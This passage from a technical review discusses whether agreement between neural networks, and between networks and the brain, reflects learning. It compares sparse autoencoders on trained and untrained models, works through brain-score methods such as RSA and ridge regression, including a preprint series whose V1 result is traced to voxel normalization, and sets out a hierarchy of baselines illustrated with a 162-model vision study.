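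Text fits this description very closely. Exactly one of about 50,000 tokens is present at each position, so z has a single 1 and D is the embedding matrix. The SAE for the largest Pythia model has about five latents per token. The SAE for the smallest model, which has 512 units per layer, has only 32,768 latents, fewer than the number of tokens. This may be part of the reason explanation scores rose with model size for every version except the control. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that latents become more specific as SAEs get larger.

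To test whether random networks also create sparsity, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 features represented in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and spread. They trained SAEs on both datasets, and then on the outputs of a random two-layer network given each dataset as input.

On the original data, the SAEs needed far fewer active latents for the structured inputs than for the noise to explain the same share of the variance. This difference was much smaller after the data passed through the random network. The outputs were fairly sparse for both kinds of input, which suggests that the network created some sparsity. Similarly, both word vectors and their matching noise became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

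The paper doesn't settle which explanation matters more in transformers, but preservation must account for much of the explanation scores. The model that predicts a latent's activity is given only the text, so it can succeed only if that activity is related to the text. Sparsity that a network creates out of noise has no such relation, so it could raise explained variance but couldn't help anyone explain a latent as "the word *vegetables*".

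### Earlier results with random transformers

Two earlier studies found a clear difference between trained and random networks. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract features from a one-layer transformer and from a version with random weights. Many of the random version's latents were for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that learning creates a richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone does.

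Like Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found mostly single-token latents in random networks. The two groups reached different conclusions largely because they used different methods. Bricken and colleagues inspected the latents and gave little weight to the single-token ones, whereas Heap and colleagues averaged automatic scores, which count a latent that responds only to the token "file" as a full success. The layer may matter too, since Bricken and colleagues studied the transformer's MLP neurons, while Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which carries each token's embedding forward directly.

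The second study, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), used transformers trained on records of chess and Othello games. Because the moves determine the position of every piece, the researchers could check latents against known facts, such as whether a knight is on a particular square. SAEs trained on random versions of these networks did worse.

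We would expect this if random networks mainly preserve the identity of tokens. A latent that recognizes the latest move gives little information about the rest of the board, which depends on all the earlier moves. In ordinary text, recognizing a token is often enough for a good explanation. The board-game test is therefore much harder to pass without learning, but it requires a domain where researchers already know what the network should represent.

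### Randomizing the SAE instead of the network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and restricted what the SAE could learn. They used three baselines:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the latents' directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.
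- In the Frozen Encoder, random weights determine what activates each latent. Training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B, and compared them with fully trained ones on four measures: explained variance, an automatic explanation score, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing finds the single latent that best predicts a concept, such as a positive product review, and measures its accuracy. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

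In the paper's headline comparison, the baselines score 0.87 on explanations, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They score 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline scores come from different baselines, and no single one does this well on all three measures. The table gives results for one type of SAE in the middle of Gemma, with about 160 latents active at a time.

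| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder, cosine at least 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen Decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen Decoder, directions drawn to match the activations' covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
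| Frozen Encoder, uniformly random directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing score of 0.69 comes from a Frozen Decoder whose random directions follow the covariance of the trained network's activations, so the decoder starts with some information about the network. The editing score of 0.73 comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and it falls to about 0.56 when the decoder is completely frozen.

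The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also not fully random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The decoder can therefore learn to align partly with a given feature, which may be enough for good editing, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that it has practically no chance of aligning fully.

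The explanation scores also need careful interpretation. An explanation describes when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and the Soft-Frozen baseline's encoder is fully trained. The Frozen Encoder baseline is a more direct test, and it does much worse: only about 30% of its latents score above 0.7.

The paper's claim that the baselines "match" full training is slightly overstated. Over three runs of each SAE, full training gave significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and significantly higher probing or editing scores in 41 of 60. Three runs are too few to show that the scores are equal in the other 19. Still, the gaps in probing are small given how much the SAEs differ in what they could learn. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

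In another experiment, they generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. One type recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. Heap and colleagues saw nearly perfect recovery in their own artificial data, but that data had only twice as many features as dimensions, not 32 times as many. Two SAEs might therefore learn the same common features and both miss most of the rest.

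The two controls test different parts of the argument for universality. Heap and colleagues left the network untrained, so their results bear on whether a latent is evidence that the network learned something. Korznikov and colleagues left part of the SAE untrained. Even their Frozen Encoder reads activations from a trained network, so a good score may still depend on what that network learned. Their results bear on whether the latents are the network's own features or one workable way of dividing up its activations. They describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method.

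### Latents that could recur without learning

Researchers can't directly compare the directions of latents from two networks, because the networks have separate activation spaces. They can instead run both networks on the same text and compare when the latents are active. If SAEs on two untrained networks each have a latent for "vegetables", they will be active at the same positions and have a correlation close to 1. As with single units, such a match would easily pass a permutation test.

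Latents for single words, word fragments and punctuation marks are therefore the most likely to recur without learning, while a latent for house numbers in addresses is much less likely to. A study that reports only the share of latents with a match in another model counts both kinds together.

Single-token latents from untrained networks might not match across networks in practice. Many of the latents that Heap and colleagues print combine unrelated tokens. The explanation for one latent from a re-randomized network includes "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog". Random embeddings give no reason to group these words, so an SAE trained on another untrained network would probably group them differently.

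In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, while GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. On an untrained network, an SAE of that size would have to group tokens or leave some out. Which tokens it grouped or left out might depend on the seed, so fewer of its latents might reappear.

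In the trained GPT-2, the latents that reappear across SAEs are not mainly trivial ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable latents, which almost always reappear, with unstable ones, which almost never do. The word "substring" occurs in 11.3% of the explanations for stable latents and 38.9% of those for unstable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 32.0% and 4.1%. Removing stable latents also damages the reconstruction much more than removing unstable ones. These results make it less likely that latents recur in trained networks just because they recognize tokens, although all 96 SAEs were trained on the same network.

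A search for matching latents could also miss structure that two networks share. The unstable latents of different SAEs lie in much the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space, even though few of them match individually. Each SAE seems to divide that region differently.

Heap and colleagues scored each network's latents separately and did not match them between networks. For a direct control, researchers would train SAEs of the same size on two untrained transformers with different seeds but the same tokenizer, then match their latents by activity on the same text. They would repeat this with two trained transformers and compare the match rates at each level of token entropy. If the trained networks had a higher match rate only among low-entropy latents, training would mostly have led them to recognize tokens in similar ways. A higher match rate among well-explained, high-entropy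 latents would be much better evidence that the trained networks had learned the same features.

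## Comparing untrained networks with the brain

Two trained language models usually have similar architectures and learn from overlapping collections of text, so it isn't very surprising that some of their latents match. A brain has much less in common with either of them, so when a network trained to name objects responds to photographs somewhat as the visual cortex does, researchers can present this as stronger evidence of universality than agreement between two networks. If such different systems arrive at the same solution, the solution probably reflects the problem they both had to solve. This reasoning resembles a familiar argument about the eyes of octopuses and humans, which evolved separately but both focus an image with a lens.

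An untrained network is a useful control for this argument too, but it removes learning only from the network, because the brain in the comparison has already evolved and learned. If the two match, the match must come from the images that both received, the network's architecture or the measure used to compare them. The designers of convolutional networks took ideas from the primate visual system, so a match that comes from convolution may partly reflect what they copied.

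### Regression and RSA

Researchers record the brain's responses to pictures using electrodes, which measure the firing of single neurons, or fMRI, which gives one number per voxel for each picture. They then compare the recordings with a network's activations for the same pictures, usually by regression or RSA.

In regression, the researcher predicts each voxel's response y from the activations x₁, x₂, … of the network's units:

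ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The researcher chooses the constant b and the weights w to make the predictions as accurate as possible on one set of pictures. Because there are often more units than pictures, she usually adds a penalty on large weights, which makes the method ridge regression. She then predicts the responses to new pictures and correlates these predictions with the recorded responses. The network's score is typically the median correlation over voxels or neurons.

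RSA fits nothing, so every unit affects the network's dissimilarity table as it is.

The two methods can rank the same networks differently. Suppose a brain area responds only to the orientation of edges, and 10 of a network's 1,000 units track orientation. Regression can put nearly all its weight on those 10 units and predict the area well. RSA may give the same network a low score, because the other 990 units determine most of the network's table. *Only Brains Align with Brains* lists this sensitivity to the choice of measure as a known problem with ranking brain models.

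Regression can make untrained networks seem more like the brain than they are. With thousands of random units, some weighted combination will often follow a neuron's responses fairly well, even if no single unit behaves like the neuron. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, tested this with recordings from macaque monkeys, covering 102 neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, and 103 in V2, the next one. In V1, an AlexNet trained on labelled photographs predicted the neurons' responses only modestly better than an AlexNet with random weights.

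Yerxa and colleagues then limited how many units the regression could use for each neuron, from 5 to 1,000. With few units, the trained networks generally had a larger lead over the random network. At V1, the random network came close to the one trained on labels only when the regression could use hundreds of units. So the small difference in the ordinary score is partly due to how flexible the regression was. Similarly, the lead of trained networks in the probe results grew as the probe got less data.

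### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

Several studies have reported that untrained networks match brain activity beyond V1 as well as trained ones do, or nearly so. In *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled* (2020), Truzzi and Cusack used RSA to compare two versions of AlexNet with the human inferior temporal cortex (IT), which is involved in recognizing objects. They examined each architecture's contribution separately from that of supervised and unsupervised training. One of the two architectures, untrained, correlated better with the brain than the trained standard AlexNet did. In a workshop version of the study, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (2020), they concluded that architecture contributed more than the learned weights.

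The untrained network scored higher, but it seems to have captured different things from the trained one. In a follow-up, *Understanding CNNs* (2020), Truzzi and Cusack asked which properties of the pictures explained how well each network predicted IT. Their results supported the hypothesis that random networks capture perceptual aspects of IT, such as how things look, while trained networks capture semantic aspects, such as what things are. This difference would not be visible from the score alone, as in the example of dogs and cars in bright and dim light.

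Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025), in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, used a fitted linear mapping to compare dozens of wide networks with random weights to recordings from monkeys and humans, varying the networks' number of dimensions and architecture type. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, convolutional networks with certain changes in dimensionality came "strikingly close" to classic pretrained models. In a commentary on the study, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) take the results to show that structure alone can help explain the alignment between brains and models.

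A very wide random layer gives the regression many more features to combine, so part of these networks' score may come from their width. Width can't be the whole explanation, though, if other architectures gain less from being widened. Comparing architectures is therefore more informative about convolution than any single score.

Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, searched for architectures that match the brain and found networks with random weights that scored higher than pretrained classification models, under both regression and RSA. But using brain scores to choose an architecture puts information about the brain into the design. This is similar to choosing which connections to keep in a random network, which is a form of training. The resulting networks show how much an architecture can achieve, but they are no longer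 neutral controls, because a fair control needs an architecture designed without consulting the brain data.

Other evidence favours trained networks. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021) reports that trained models accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in human IT than untrained ones. Fitting the relative weights of the models' features to the brain data improved the match by a further 124%. Fitting therefore made a larger difference than training, which is another reason to report fitted and unfitted scores separately.

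### Language models and simple confounds

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf and colleagues, 2021) reported that language models with random weights could predict some of the brain's responses to language. *Brain-like language processing via a shallow untrained multihead attention network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) built on this result, arguing that a shallow attention network can resemble the brain's language system without training. If so, some of the agreement between language models and brains comes from the transformer architecture rather than from training.

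Another explanation is that both the brain recordings and the untrained activations contain simple information about timing and position. In *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025), Hadidi, Feghhi and Song examined a wide range of models, methods and neural datasets. They found that positional signals and word rate, the number of words in a given stretch of time, fully accounted for untrained models' ability to predict brain activity in those datasets. These variables were also competitive with trained models.

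An untrained transformer could carry this information. Chi and colleagues showed that a probe can recover a token's position from the activations of a random transformer. Word rate could enter when researchers combine the activations of all the words a person hears during one scan. If they add the activations, for instance, a scan with eight words will tend to have a larger total than a scan with three.

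The way researchers divide the data can also inflate the score. Brain signals drift slowly, so recordings made a few seconds apart tend to be alike for reasons unrelated to language. Suppose a passage has ten sentences and the researcher puts a random three of them in the test set. Most of those three will have a neighbour in the training set, so a model that represents only the approximate place in the passage can predict their recordings from those of their neighbours. Hadidi and colleagues found that such shuffled splits had contributed to influential but spurious findings, though they add that many studies in the field avoid these pitfalls. Holding out whole passages avoids the problem.

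In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and Song also studied trained models and found that, on one dataset, sentence length, sentence position and static word vectors could explain most of the models' scores. A static vector is the same for a word in every sentence, although the researchers first replaced pronouns with the words they stood for. Word senses and sentence structure explained a little more. The results also undermine the evidence that a transformer's architecture makes its computations more brain-like.

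Even given these criticisms, confounds don't explain all of the agreement between language models and the brain. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations persist after dimensionality reduction and with other similarity measures, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. That specificity would be hard to explain if the architecture alone produced the correlations.

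*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 8 model sizes and 34 training checkpoints, up to 300 billion tokens. During roughly the first 2 billion tokens, alignment with the brain's language network was closely related to how well the models predicted text. The relationship was weaker afterwards. Alignment tracked knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than world knowledge and reasoning. Training on language therefore seems to improve the match, mostly early on.

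Still, training may add something fairly simple. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared models with the brains of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English or French. The models predicted brain activity in all three languages, but neither the surprisal of each word nor the compression of each layer's representation could reproduce the pattern of prediction scores across layers. The study's alternative explanation is stable correspondences between word meanings. If that is right, the models and the brain share information about words but may not process sentences in the same way.

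### A V1 result that changed with the analysis

A series of preprints from 2026 shows how an untrained control can mislead. In April, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) reported that untrained networks resembled human V1 more closely than trained ones. Leutenegger trained a small convolutional network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels, then compared it and an untrained network of the same design with fMRI recordings of three people who viewed 720 photographs of objects from the THINGS collection. Both networks received the photographs at 224 by 224 pixels.

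In the revised text, the average RSA score over five seeds was 0.053 for the untrained network and 0.022 for the trained one. The untrained network also scored higher in V2. Leutenegger took this to mean that, at this resolution, architecture mattered more for early visual areas than how a network learned.

In May, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) tracked the score during training, using whichever layer matched V1 best. The score fell from 0.102 to 0.011 after one pass through the training images. This seemed to explain the April result, since training apparently destroyed a similarity to V1 that the architecture provided. The preprint also claimed that some more biologically plausible learning rules preserved the similarity better, but the training-mode error mentioned earlier caused that difference.

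By August, Leutenegger had found that the result depended on image resolution. At 224 pixels, the untrained network scored 0.030 higher than the trained one. At 32 pixels, the size of the training images, the difference was −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.009. Most of the change came from the trained network, whose score fell from 0.046 to 0.023 as the resolution rose, while the untrained network's score rose from 0.045 to 0.053.

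The unfamiliar size of the images did not explain why the trained network did worse. Leutenegger tested two larger networks that had learned from 224-pixel images, a ResNet-50 and an image transformer called Swin-Tiny, and they too matched V1 best at low resolution. He also repeated the main comparison with photographs reduced to 32 pixels and then enlarged, so that they contained no additional detail. The untrained network still led by 0.035 at 224 pixels. Missing normalization statistics, simple edge filters and overall brightness did not explain the pattern either, and the August paper left the mechanism open.

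In November, Leutenegger traced the advantage to the way he had normalized the brain data. For each voxel, he had subtracted its average over all 9,840 trials and divided by its standard deviation. But the 720 photographs came from a single scanning session, and a voxel that averages zero over the whole experiment can still average above or below zero in one session. The patterns for all 720 photographs therefore shared a profile, with some voxels consistently high and others consistently low.

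Subtracting this session-mean profile reduced the untrained network's advantage from +0.030 to +0.005. The dependence on resolution also disappeared when Leutenegger standardized each of the network's units. August's resolution explanation therefore depended on the same analysis choices as the result it was meant to explain.

Leutenegger then predicted that leaving the shared profile in would create the advantage in another dataset, the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). He recorded the prediction before downloading the unnormalized responses. NSD contains responses from eight people, and he used 515 photographs that all of them had seen three times. The table shows the untrained network's RSA score at V1 minus the trained network's.

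| Data | Treatment of the voxel responses | Untrained minus trained | People with untrained ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | Not normalized | +0.100 | 3 of 3 |
| THINGS | Normalized over all sessions | +0.030 | 3 of 3 |
| THINGS | Normalized within the session | +0.005 | 3 of 3 |
| NSD | Not normalized | +0.116 | 8 of 8 |
| NSD | Normalized over all sessions | −0.012 | 0 of 8 |
| NSD | Normalized within each session | −0.012 | 0 of 8 |

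Normalizing over all sessions worked in NSD because the presentations of the 515 photographs were spread over 30 sessions, so no single session's profile was common to all of them. It also worked for a separate set of THINGS photographs shown over 12 sessions, where it reduced the untrained advantage from +0.078 to 0.000.

### How a shared profile raises the score

These studies used RSA with correlation distance (1 minus the correlation between two pictures' patterns). The correlation subtracts each picture's average over voxels but not each voxel's average over pictures, so any voxel profile shared by all the pictures remains in the patterns.

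Suppose each picture's pattern is the shared profile multiplied by some strength, plus a part specific to that picture. Let the profile and the specific parts have the same variance over voxels, and let the specific parts be unrelated to one another. High-contrast pictures evoke the profile with strength 2 and low-contrast pictures with strength 1. (These numbers are invented.) The correlation between two pictures with strengths a and c is then

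ac / √((a² + 1)(c² + 1))

Half the pictures have high contrast, so the average strength is 1.5. Subtracting each voxel's average over pictures leaves strengths of +0.5 and −0.5.

| Pair of pictures | Correlation with the profile left in | Correlation after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Both high contrast | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One of each | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Both low contrast | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With the profile left in, any two high-contrast pictures look alike, even a zebra and a staircase. The order of the entries in the brain's table depends mostly on how strongly the pictures drive V1. A network's table can have the same order because some of the network's units are active for nearly every picture but respond more to some pictures than to others. The two tables will then correlate even if the brain and the network have nothing in common except which pictures evoke a strong response.

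The effect favoured the untrained network because response strength determined more of its table. In NSD, without normalization, the brain's table correlated at 0.88 with a table built only from response strengths. The corresponding figure was 0.56 for the untrained network and 0.21 for the trained one. But the untrained network was no better at predicting which pictures would evoke a strong response in V1. Its response strengths correlated at 0.189 with the brain's, against 0.187 for the trained network. Training had apparently made other differences between pictures more important in the network's table, and this lowered its score against a brain table that reflected little except response strength.

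Leutenegger checked this account by statistically removing the response-strength pattern from both the brain's table and the network's. In NSD, the untrained network's advantage fell from +0.116 to −0.009. In THINGS, an advantage of +0.021 remained when he did the same with unnormalized responses. The untrained network also stayed ahead in THINGS, by 0.023, when he used Euclidean distance, which is unaffected by a profile common to all pictures. Neither result appeared in NSD, and he does not explain them.

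Regression avoids the problem because a shared profile only adds a constant to each voxel. The intercept b absorbs this constant, which also does not affect a correlation over pictures. With ridge regression on V1, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one for all five seeds in THINGS and all eight people in NSD.

These papers are preprints, and the November author is an independent researcher revising his own claim. He wrote down the plan for the ridge regression in advance but did not register it publicly, and he already knew some of the results when he ran the full analysis. Of the 88 predictions he evaluated, 24 failed, and he lists them. The prediction about the second dataset is the most convincing part, because his explanation could easily have failed there. But the explanation covers only his own V1 result. It can't account for the scores that Kazemian and colleagues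 obtained with a fitted linear mapping, and he did not reanalyse Truzzi and Cusack's IT data.

### Brightness, contrast and object areas

Even after the correction, the trained network's lead at V1 was weak evidence that it shared learned features with the brain. Leutenegger also ran the regression on two simple maps computed directly from each photograph, one of brightness and one of local contrast. Together, these maps predicted V1 better than every network he tested with regression, in both datasets.

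With the maps averaged over the whole picture, the baseline had two numbers per photograph. It scored 0.081 on THINGS, while the trained network scored 0.064 with 32 numbers. With each picture divided into a four-by-four grid, the baseline scored 0.417 on NSD, the trained network 0.395 and the untrained network 0.342. Comparing only the two networks would have shown that training helped, but not that a description of brightness and contrast scored higher than the trained network.

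The choice of input baseline matters too. In THINGS, regressions on the pixels and on a set of standard edge filters scored between −0.006 and 0.021, well below the networks. Anyone who used only those baselines would have concluded that the networks added a great deal to the information in the images. But in the monkey recordings, Yerxa and colleagues found that hand-designed filters for orientation and spatial frequency substantially outperformed learned models at V1. The two studies differ in species, recording method and images, so perhaps no single input baseline is strong enough for every dataset.

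However, the baseline scored below both the trained and the untrained network in an object-selective region that Leutenegger defined in NSD. In THINGS, he found a small effect of learning in the lateral occipital complex (LOC), an area that responds to objects. In the resolution sweep, the trained network's RSA score in LOC was higher than the untrained network's for all five seeds, by 0.012 at 32 pixels and 0.011 at 224 pixels. A difference of 0.007 remained after he standardized the units. The effect largely disappeared when he removed fine detail from the photographs before enlarging them, so it seems to depend on natural image content.

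An advantage of 0.01 is tiny, but the data limit how high any score can go. One way to estimate the limit is to correlate each person's table with the average of the others' tables. In LOC this gave only 0.018, because the three people's tables hardly agreed and each person had seen every photograph only once. In V1 it gave 0.051 for THINGS and 0.516 for NSD, where Leutenegger averaged three viewings of each photograph. A V1 score of 0.05 would therefore be about as high as the data allow in THINGS but very poor in NSD.

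### Practical rules for brain comparisons

Researchers who use RSA should centre both the brain responses and the network responses. For the brain, this means subtracting each voxel's average, taken either within a session or over the pictures in the analysis. For the network, it means subtracting each unit's average over the same pictures. CKA already includes this step, but RSA with correlation distance does not. Researchers can have good reasons to keep the average profile, for example if a study is about which parts of an area respond most. They should then report the result with and without it.

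Researchers should also vary more than one analysis choice. Leutenegger combined four ways of normalizing the units, three distance measures and three ways of normalizing the voxels. Some of the 36 combinations are mathematically equivalent, which leaves 28 distinct analyses. In THINGS, the 95% interval lay entirely above zero in 5 of them, favouring the untrained network, and entirely below zero in 9, favouring the trained one. The other 14 were inconclusive. The ranking therefore depends on the method, and someone who ran only one of these analyses could have published either conclusion. The count doesn't establish which conclusion is right, because the analyses share the same data and some suit a given question better than others.

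An input baseline should use the same regression or RSA as the networks. For vision, it should include at least brightness, contrast and oriented filters. For language, it should include position, word rate, sentence length and static word vectors. The language test set should consist of whole passages. If the baseline does as well as the trained network, the brain score is little evidence that the network and the brain learned the same features.

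Finally, researchers should repeat the comparison on a second dataset with different pictures and differently processed recordings. More seeds would not have exposed the problem at V1, because the shared profile was in the brain data and affected every seed the same way. In NSD, none of the 28 analyses clearly favoured the untrained network with the standard normalization, but one did with unnormalized responses, and the original preprints had used that analysis.

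## Separating architecture from learning with a set of baselines

Leutenegger's V1 comparison needed both an untrained network and an input baseline, because each excludes a different explanation of a high score. Researchers therefore need several baselines before they can attribute agreement between networks to learning.

### An order for the baselines

The baselines can go in an order in which each one lets in a source of agreement that the previous one kept out.

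| Baseline | What can still produce agreement | What trained networks rule out by scoring clearly higher |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, or shuffled pairing of the inputs | The measure, including any search for the best match | The score is an artefact of the measure |
| The raw input in place of one network | The same, plus resemblances among the inputs | The networks only preserve the arrangement of the inputs |
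| Two untrained networks | The same, plus the architecture and the distribution of starting weights | Networks of this design agree this much without learning |
| One untrained and one trained network | The same, plus learning in one of the two | Trained networks share only what they had at the start |
| Networks trained on random labels or on other data | The same, plus learning in both, but not from the real labels or the same data | Any training at all would have produced the agreement |
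| Trained networks of different architectures | Everything except a shared architecture | See below |

Unlike the other rows, the last row removes a source of agreement. A high score there is the interesting result because it means the agreement doesn't depend on a shared design.

The scores need not rise from row to row, because training may replace what the untrained networks had in common.

### A worked example with 162 vision models

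Mahner and colleagues ran most of these comparisons with a single procedure. For each model they took the activations z of the next-to-last layer for photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, twelve of each. They then converted distances between photographs into similarities from 0 to 1:

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The constant σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance, and they tuned it for each model.

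The next step approximately factorizes the similarity table S as WWᵀ, where W has no negative entries, one row per photograph and 50 columns, each of which is a dimension. A dimension with large values for photographs of food and values near zero elsewhere makes any two photographs of food similar.

To compare two models, Mahner and colleagues paired their dimensions one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total match. The match between dimensions w and v is their squared cosine:

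match = (w · v)² / (‖w‖² · ‖v‖²)

Even unrelated dimensions match somewhat, because their entries are never negative. For example, if two dimensions are each active, at equal strength, for a random half of the photographs, their cosine is about 0.5 and their match is about 0.25. So the procedure also calibrates every match against 1,000 shuffles of the photographs. A dimension's universality is its average calibrated match across the other 161 models.

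The highest universality of any dimension was 0.54, averaged across the other models. The ceiling was 0.84, found by repeating the factorization on the same activations with different starting values. An average of 0.54 could come from a moderate match in every other model, or from a match of 0.84 in about two-thirds of them and none in the rest. As the paper notes, a ceiling that also included retraining the network would probably be lower, so 0.54 may be closer to the maximum than the 0.84 ceiling implies.

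| What they scored | Compared with | Mean universality |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 162 trained models | 0.030 |
| The 50 main components of the pixels | 162 trained models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks, 79 architectures | 162 trained models | 0.047 |
| Trained models | One another | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks, 79 architectures | One another | 0.223 |

(One of the 162 "trained" models is in fact an untrained baseline, which hardly affects the averages.)

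Noise has a mean score of 0.030, slightly above zero. Mahner and colleagues explain that about 5% of its matches pass the shuffled threshold by chance, while the procedure sets the rest to zero. But those 5% would have to average 0.6 to produce that mean, so something else probably contributes. The 0.030 is still a usable floor for the other scores.

### What the two untrained scores mean

The near-floor score for untrained networks, 0.047, comes from comparing them with trained ones. They agree with one another about as much as trained networks do. Untrained networks of many designs therefore share dimensions when they process the same photographs, but these are mostly different from the ones trained networks share.

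Evidence about content supports the same conclusion. Mahner and colleagues used the first-layer features of an untrained ResNet-50 to predict the trained models' dimensions. The predictions were fairly accurate for dimensions that human raters had called visual, such as those for colour or texture, but their accuracy was almost unrelated to how universal a dimension was. Predictions from language-model vectors for the objects' names were much more accurate for the more universal dimensions (the correlation between accuracy and universality was 0.62).

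The untrained networks' agreement could come from the photographs or from operations that many architectures share, and the controls don't show which. Mahner and colleagues compared the pixels only with trained models, so the pixel baseline can't distinguish between these explanations. Scoring the pixel dimensions against the untrained networks would help.

The structure that untrained networks share is also somewhat related to human judgments. In one test, people saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. Trained models predicted the choice 43.8% of the time and untrained networks 35.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Untrained networks that shared more with other untrained networks also predicted the choices better (r = 0.67), although one outlying network may affect that correlation. Human choices presumably depend partly on how things look, and random layers preserve some of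 that information.

Among trained models, however, those with more universal dimensions better predicted recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques (r = 0.74), a relationship that was absent among untrained networks (r = 0.06).

The untrained control applies only to the next-to-last layer. Trained models agreed more at earlier depths, with a mean universality of 0.377 near the input. This higher agreement may not come from learning, because untrained networks could also agree more in their early layers, where they have altered the photographs least. The control therefore has to be repeated at each depth.

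### Why subtraction doesn't give the learned share

The trained score minus the untrained score is not the share due to learning, because the difference can be negative. With these figures it is 0.196 − 0.223 = −0.027.

The two groups are not comparable. The untrained group has one network for each architecture, while the trained group includes 25 copies of ResNet-50 that each learned a single visual task, and these score low. Subtraction would still be wrong if the groups were matched.

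Suppose a similarity table can contain a brightness pattern, an object pattern and a part that is unique to each network, all unrelated to one another. If the patterns make up shares p and q of the squared size of every table in a group, then the CKA between two networks in that group is p + q. Let the untrained networks have p = 0.6 and q = 0, so that they score 0.6. The table shows three things that training might do. (All the numbers are invented.)

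| Effect of training | Brightness share p | Object share q | Trained pair | Trained minus untrained | Trained with untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds objects to brightness | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Replaces brightness with objects | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Replaces brightness, but networks also diverge | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.24 |

Subtraction gives the correct object share only in the top row. In the middle row the difference is again 0.1, although 0.6 of the trained agreement is about objects. The mixed comparison in the last column distinguishes these two cases.

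The mixed score becomes easier to read after dividing it by the geometric mean of the other two:

overlap = mixed / √(untrained × trained)

The result is 1 if the two groups share the same structure and 0 if what they share is unrelated. It is 0.93 in the top row and 0.38 in the middle one. The figures from Mahner and colleagues give about 0.22, or 0.09 after subtracting the noise level from all three scores. These two estimates are rough because the scores are averages of calibrated squared cosines, while the formula assumes plain squared cosines.

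A score's upper limit causes another problem. If two untrained networks already score 0.95 out of 1, training can add at most 0.05, however much it changes them. Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain, (trained − untrained)/(1 − untrained), turns a rise from 0.95 to 0.98 into 0.6. But this still assumes that training keeps the agreement between the untrained networks and adds to it.

Subtraction also treats architecture and learning as separate contributions, although an architecture can affect what a network learns. Suppose two untrained convolutional networks have a similarity score of 0, two trained ones score 0.5, and a trained convolutional network and a trained transformer score 0.3. The trained networks agree more when they share an architecture, even though the untrained score suggests that architecture contributes nothing.

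### Varying architecture, objective and data separately

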